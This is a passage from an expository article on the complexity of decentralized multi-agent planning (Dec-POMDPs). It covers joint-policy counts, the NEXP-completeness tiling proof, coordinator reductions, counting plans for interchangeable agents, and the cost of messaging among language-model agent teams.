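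They also studied two sensors that each send one bit to a centre, which raises an alarm only if both bits are 1. Minimising the chance of a wrong decision is NP-hard even if the two readings together would always reveal the truth. The problem becomes easy if the readings are independent given whether the danger is real. Each sensor then only needs a threshold for how suspicious a reading must be to send a 1. With 100 possible readings per sensor, this leaves 101² = 10,201 pairs of rules to check instead of 2²⁰⁰.

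### Counting joint policies

When agents act several times, an agent can base each action on everything it has seen so far. With o possible observations per step, there is one situation at the first step, o at the second, o² at the third, and so on. Over τ steps this makes (o^τ − 1)/(o − 1) situations. With a actions in each situation and N agents, the number of deterministic joint policies is

a^(N(o^τ − 1)/(o − 1)).

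For two actions and two observations, the counts are:

| Steps | Plans for one agent | Joint policies, two agents | Joint policies, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 4 | 32,768 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁹³ |

A planning problem can have many possible policies and still be easy. A controller that sees both agents' observations and chooses both actions has four joint observations and four joint actions per step. Over three steps, it has 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, compared with 16,384 for the two separate agents. But its problem is easier, because it can work backwards and pick the best joint action in each of its 21 situations separately, considering only 84 options in total. Two separate agents can't do this, because the value of one agent's action after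 a given history depends on what its partner does after every history the partner might have had.

### Tiling a grid with a trillion cells

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), proved that deciding whether some joint policy for a Dec-POMDP reaches a target reward on average is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards. The input consists of the Dec-POMDP's tables, the target reward, and a number of steps smaller than the number of states.

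The first half of the proof shows that the problem is in NEXP, because writing down and evaluating a joint policy takes at most exponential time. The second half translates a known NEXP-complete problem into a team task. In that problem, an n × n grid must be filled with tiles, following rules about which tiles may be adjacent and which tile goes in the top left corner. The input gives n in binary, so 21 digits are enough to specify n = 2²⁰, which gives a grid of about 1.1 trillion cells.

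An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), has a simpler version of this translation:

1. Chance picks two cells of the grid, one bit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the bits of the first cell and agent 2 only those of the second. For n = 2²⁰ this takes 80 steps.
2. Each agent names a tile for its cell.
3. The agents receive 0 if their tiles could belong to one correct tiling, and −1 otherwise. They must name the same tile for the same cell and compatible tiles for neighbouring cells, and agent 1 must name the required tile if it gets the corner.

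If a correct tiling exists, both agents can follow it and always receive 0. If they always receive 0, their answers must agree on every cell and form a correct tiling. So deciding whether the team can reach an average of 0 also decides whether a correct tiling exists.

This is the map game again, except that the map game's description lists every country, while here a short description produces a trillion possible observations for each agent. The description stays short because the state tracks only how the two cells relate, not the cells themselves, and it can do so one bit at a time. For example, to check whether one column number is one higher than another, the process compares their bits from the lowest up, as in adding 1 by hand. Going from the smaller number to the larger, the lowest bits must change from 1 to 0 until the first 0 changes to 1, and all higher bits must match.

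In this version, neither agent can see how the cells relate. The 2002 proof covers the case in which the agents' observations together always reveal the full state, which is harder to arrange. If the agents learned before choosing tiles that their cells were neighbours, they could adapt their choices. Bernstein and colleagues therefore make them choose first and then repeat the bits of their cells, which the process uses to compute how the cells relate. To deter misreporting, the process stores one random bit of each agent's cell and shows it only to the partner. An agent that misreports any bit risks a reward of −1, since it can't know which bit the process will check.

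Unlike NP-hardness or CLS-completeness, NEXP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption. The exact statement depends on what the agents see and how long they act:

| Agents | Number of steps | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | Smaller than the number of states | P-complete (polynomial time) |
| One agent with a partial view | Smaller than the number of states | PSPACE-complete (polynomial memory) |
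| Two agents with private observations | One decision each | NP-hard |
| Two or more agents with private observations | Smaller than the number of states | NEXP-complete |
| One or more agents with a partial view | Infinite | Undecidable (no algorithm always gives an answer) |

The tiling proof concerns exact optimality. It does not by itself rule out a fast method for finding nearly optimal policies, because a pair of plans that breaks the rules for only one pair of cells loses very little on average, about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ when n = 2²⁰. However, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) cites a 2003 result that approximating the best joint policy is also NEXP-hard in the worst case.

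The number of histories still grows even when nothing is random after the start, as You and colleagues explain. If the agents are unsure which state they started in, each still has to plan for many observation sequences its partner might have had.

### Free messages and a coordinator

If agents can tell each other everything they see, immediately and without penalty, they can act like a single agent. Goldman and Zilberstein note that planning is then P-complete if the pooled observations reveal the full state. If some of the state remains hidden, the team faces the same problem as one agent with a partial view.

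Planning becomes difficult again when agents wait longer to share information. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 1982 method that is tractable when agents share state information at every step, even if it arrives one step late. They also describe a later method for agents that share it only every K steps, but the planner's state space grows doubly exponentially with K.

An imaginary *coordinator* helps to explain this growth. It sees only the information that all agents share. At each step it gives every agent a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might have seen privately. Each agent then applies its rule to what it has actually seen. Every agent can work out the same prescriptions from the shared information, so no real coordinator is needed. Garrido-Merchán credits Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues (2013) with proving that this approach turns planning for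 a team that shares part of its history into an exactly equivalent single-agent problem.

The coordinator's problem has one decision-maker but can have a huge number of actions. In the lift example, each robot has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator chooses among the same 16 pairs of plans as before. If two agents each have ten possible private observations and three actions, there are 59,049 prescriptions per agent and about 3.5 billion pairs. If each agent has two actions and has made K private observations with two possible values since the last exchange, it has 2^(2^K) prescriptions, which is 4 for K = 1 and about 4.3 billion for K = 5.

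*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, 2020) uses neural networks to extend this approach to larger games. The method found a best joint policy in most runs of two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions. A related exact reduction tracks a probability distribution over states and the agents' histories. Garrido-Merchán points out that this reduction requires the transition and observation probabilities, so learning agents without a model can't use it directly.

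### Agents that affect each other only through the reward

Planning also gets easier if the agents hardly interact. Suppose two rovers explore separate areas, neither can affect where the other goes or what it sees, and their observations together reveal the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that finding the best joint policy is then NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete.

Planning is easier here because each rover needs to know only its current position and the time. Its earlier positions give it no further information about its partner. With ten positions and five steps, a plan covers at most 50 combinations of position and time, while a plan based on the full sequence of observations would cover 11,111 situations. With two actions, each rover still has 2⁵⁰ possible plans, but each plan is short enough to write down and check quickly, which puts the problem in NP. The problem remains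 NP-hard because the reward can still depend on both rovers' choices, as in the team decision problem.

If the rovers also have a single meeting point and every movement costs the same, planning takes only polynomial time, because each rover can follow its own best route there. But Goldman and Zilberstein show that planning for agents with a common goal is still NEXP-complete in general, since a correct tiling can itself be the goal.

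### Counting plans for interchangeable agents

If agents are interchangeable, a planner only has to track how many agents follow each plan, not which ones. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, August 2026) develops this idea for agents with the same possible actions and observations. It requires that swapping two agents' actions or observations not change any reward or probability.

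With p plans available to each of N agents, the number of ways to distribute the agents over the plans is

(N + p − 1)! / (N! (p − 1)!).

With two actions, two observations and three steps, each agent has p = 128 possible policies. Ten agents have 137!/(10! × 127!), or about 4.6 × 10¹⁴, distributions over these policies, compared with 1.2 × 10²¹ joint policies. Unlike parameter sharing, using distributions still allows agents to behave differently. In the two-taxi game, for example, sending one taxi home and one to work is one of the three possible distributions.

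The reduction factor can never exceed the number of ways to rearrange the agents, which is 2 for two agents and 10!, or about 3.6 million, for ten. In a two-step version of Dec-Tiger, each agent has 27 plans, and counting reduces the 729 pairs to 378. An earlier method, which counted actions and observations instead of plans, would have produced 1,296 policies. Karabulut and Braun conclude that counting plans is worthwhile only when there are many agents.

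With a fixed number of plans, the number of ways to distribute agents over plans grows polynomially in the number of agents, and Karabulut and Braun prove that the computation for an exact planning method based on these distributions does too. But the exponent depends on the number of plans. With 128 plans, the number of distributions for N agents eventually grows like N¹²⁷, so doubling a very large team multiplies it by about 10³⁸. For a hundred agents, there are about 2 × 10⁶⁶ distributions, far fewer than the 5 × 10²¹⁰ joint policies but still too many to list. A fourth step raises the number of plans per agent to 32,768 and the exponent to 32,767. The method therefore removes the exponential growth in the number of agents but not the growth with the number of steps. For thousands of similar agents, mean-field control avoids listing these distributions but is approximate.

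### Message boards that cost time

Language-model teams often share a message board, but this gives every agent the same information only if each one posts everything relevant and reads everything the others post. If eight agents each write 50,000 tokens, each has to read 350,000 tokens from the others, which takes time and fills the limited context that a model can use at once. If the agents post summaries instead, whatever they leave out remains private, as does everything they have seen since their last post.

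When messages reduce the team's reward, agents also have to plan when to send them. In the lift example, suppose robot 1 can tell robot 2 its load, but each message reduces the team's reward by c. Robot 1 always takes the left lift, and robot 2 takes the right one only if both loads are heavy. If robot 1 always sends a message, the team earns 1 − c, which beats the 0.75 it earns without messages only if c is below 0.25. If robot 1 instead sends a message only when its load is heavy, silence means "light". The team then earns 1 − c/2 on average, which beats 0.75 if c is below 0.5. This works only if robot 2 knows what silence means, so the agents have to plan their messages and actions together.

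Goldman and Zilberstein find that letting agents send messages, each of which reduces the shared reward, doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they consider. This is because if messages reduce the reward by more than they could ever add, the best plan is to send none, and the original problem remains. According to Tsitsiklis and Athans, finding the protocol that uses the fewest bits is also intractable.

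They suggest accepting some unnecessary messages while the agents act, since this can save a lot of computation beforehand. A message board can help in the same way, even if it doesn't give everyone the same information. In the lift example, one bit is enough to remove the whole loss. Agents may therefore need to share only the few observations most likely to change what a teammate should do. But choosing those observations requires some idea of the teammates' plans.
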